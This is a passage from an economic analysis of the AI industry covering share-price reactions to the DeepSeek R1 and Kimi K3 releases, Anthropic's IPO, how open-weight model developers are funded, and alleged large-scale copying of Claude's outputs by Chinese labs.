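| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

The broad index fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell most. Taboga attributes this difference to R1 changing expectations about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, and said that training the underlying model cost only $5.6 million. Investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell.

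K3 was priced much closer to the leading models and came with no such claim. It added another good model at an existing price, which mattered most to companies selling similar models. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved.

Other news may account for much of this. Both windows fell during earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects and describes the choice of dates as somewhat arbitrary. Choosing the window after seeing when prices moved also tends to make a reaction look larger.

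Subtracting the index's change removes some of the general market movement. Nvidia did 14 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq 100 after R1 but only 1.5 points worse after K3. After K3, OpenAI's futures did 1.9 points worse than the index and Anthropic's did 1.3 points better. These futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had sold shares to the public, and a few traders can move such prices. Still, the prices show no sign that investors expected customers to abandon the closed labs because of K3.

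Percentage falls also don't account for company size. Alphabet is so much larger than Zhipu that its 6.5% fall wiped out far more money than Zhipu's 35.1% fall. If even a small part of Alphabet's fall was due to K3, Alphabet's shareholders may have lost more from the release than Zhipu's did. Taboga's conclusion that the Chinese labs were the most exposed is right relative to their size, but it doesn't establish where most of the money was lost.

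Investors were still willing to pay a high price for Anthropic when it went public in November, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected range of $70 to $78 per share. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97, which implies a final offer price of about $83, above that range. Investors knew about the price cuts and slower growth, but they were also paying for the prospect of future models and new markets, so the share price is weak evidence about lock-in.

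### Where profit goes when one part becomes free

Taboga also draws on the history of open-source software since the 1990s. Established software companies feared that nobody would pay for their products once a good free substitute existed. Many stayed profitable by selling things that customers needed alongside the free software. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud service. Amazon sells databases built on open-source code it didn't write. Oracle, whose main product is a paid database, bought the company behind MySQL, a free database.

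Free web-server software also increased demand for databases, security and computers, because it made websites cheaper to build and businesses with websites needed all three. In Taboga's account, free software moved profit to whoever controlled a scarce complement to it, such as the computers or the relationship with the customer.

For AI, computing capacity is the clearest example of a scarce product. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year after R1 caused its shares to fall. Anthropic's margin shrank in the third quarter largely because extra capacity was so expensive, so some of what its customers spent on Claude became profit for other companies. Google and Amazon are in a stronger position because they can earn money from computing capacity, whichever model a customer chooses.

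Anthropic is trying to secure cheaper capacity and sell more than a model, but most of its revenue still depends on what it can charge for use. Taboga warns that such a company's margins may shrink before it has developed anything else to sell. SAS's record also suggests caution, since its specialised products protected its revenue but not its growth.

The history of analytics software is less useful for predicting whether companies will keep releasing free AI models, because volunteers can maintain a programming language for decades, but each new AI model needs a large budget.

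### Who pays for open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell the model without paying to train it. The inference provider Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, earns nothing from such sales unless its licence or a separate agreement gives it a share.

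Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga. Anthropic earned that much in less than two days during the third quarter. Moonshot's revenue has probably risen a lot since K3 came out, but in July it was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, 100 times its June recurring revenue. Investors are therefore funding much of its work in the hope of far higher revenue later.

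It would be difficult to recover a model's cost through token sales alone. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and its developer keeps 50 cents per million tokens after paying for computing. The developer would have to sell 200 trillion tokens to break even, which is more than three weeks of OpenRouter's entire traffic in July. It would have to do this before a better model replaced its own, while other providers competed for the same customers.

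Some developers can profit from open-weight models indirectly. Nvidia can afford to give its Nemotron models away because demand for its chips grows when more people run AI models. Alibaba can use its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. These companies could keep publishing models for years without earning anything from them directly.

China's central and local governments also help by investing in AI companies through state-guided funds, paying for computing centres, and giving companies vouchers towards computing power and data. Taboga cautions against treating any particular low price as a subsidy, since efficient engineering and commercial strategy also lower prices. Government support could continue even if private investors lose patience, but it could come with conditions on what developers may publish abroad.

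A developer that relies on investors is more exposed to bad news. After a 35.1% fall in its share price, Zhipu would have to issue about 54% more shares to raise the same amount. So a strong open-weight model like K3 can make it harder for other open-weight developers to pay for their next models.

The most immediate risk is that developers keep publishing weights but hold back their best models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and did not release its weights, according to Bloomberg. Meta had already withheld the weights of Muse Spark. This makes commercial sense, because a free model attracts users and a better paid one brings in money. A company that builds its software around the open-weight Qwen models and then needs the strongest version can buy it only from Alibaba and its partners.

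Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed labs for know-how. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude that they could use to train their own models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Closed labs have responded by hiding their models' detailed reasoning and slowing down accounts that appear to be copying the models on a large scale.

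How much this would hold back open-weight models depends on how well copying works. Taboga explains that a model trained only to imitate another learns what to do in situations like those in its examples, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. Yet K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of long office projects, so Moonshot must have done more than imitate Claude's answers, perhaps by training K3 on long tasks of its own. Moonshot's progress would probably slow without access to Claude, but not stop.

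If developers stopped publishing new weights, a company that uses Qwen to translate product descriptions could keep using its copy and might not notice for years. A company that uses Kimi for programming would soon be tempted to return to a closed lab and pay whatever the lab then charged.
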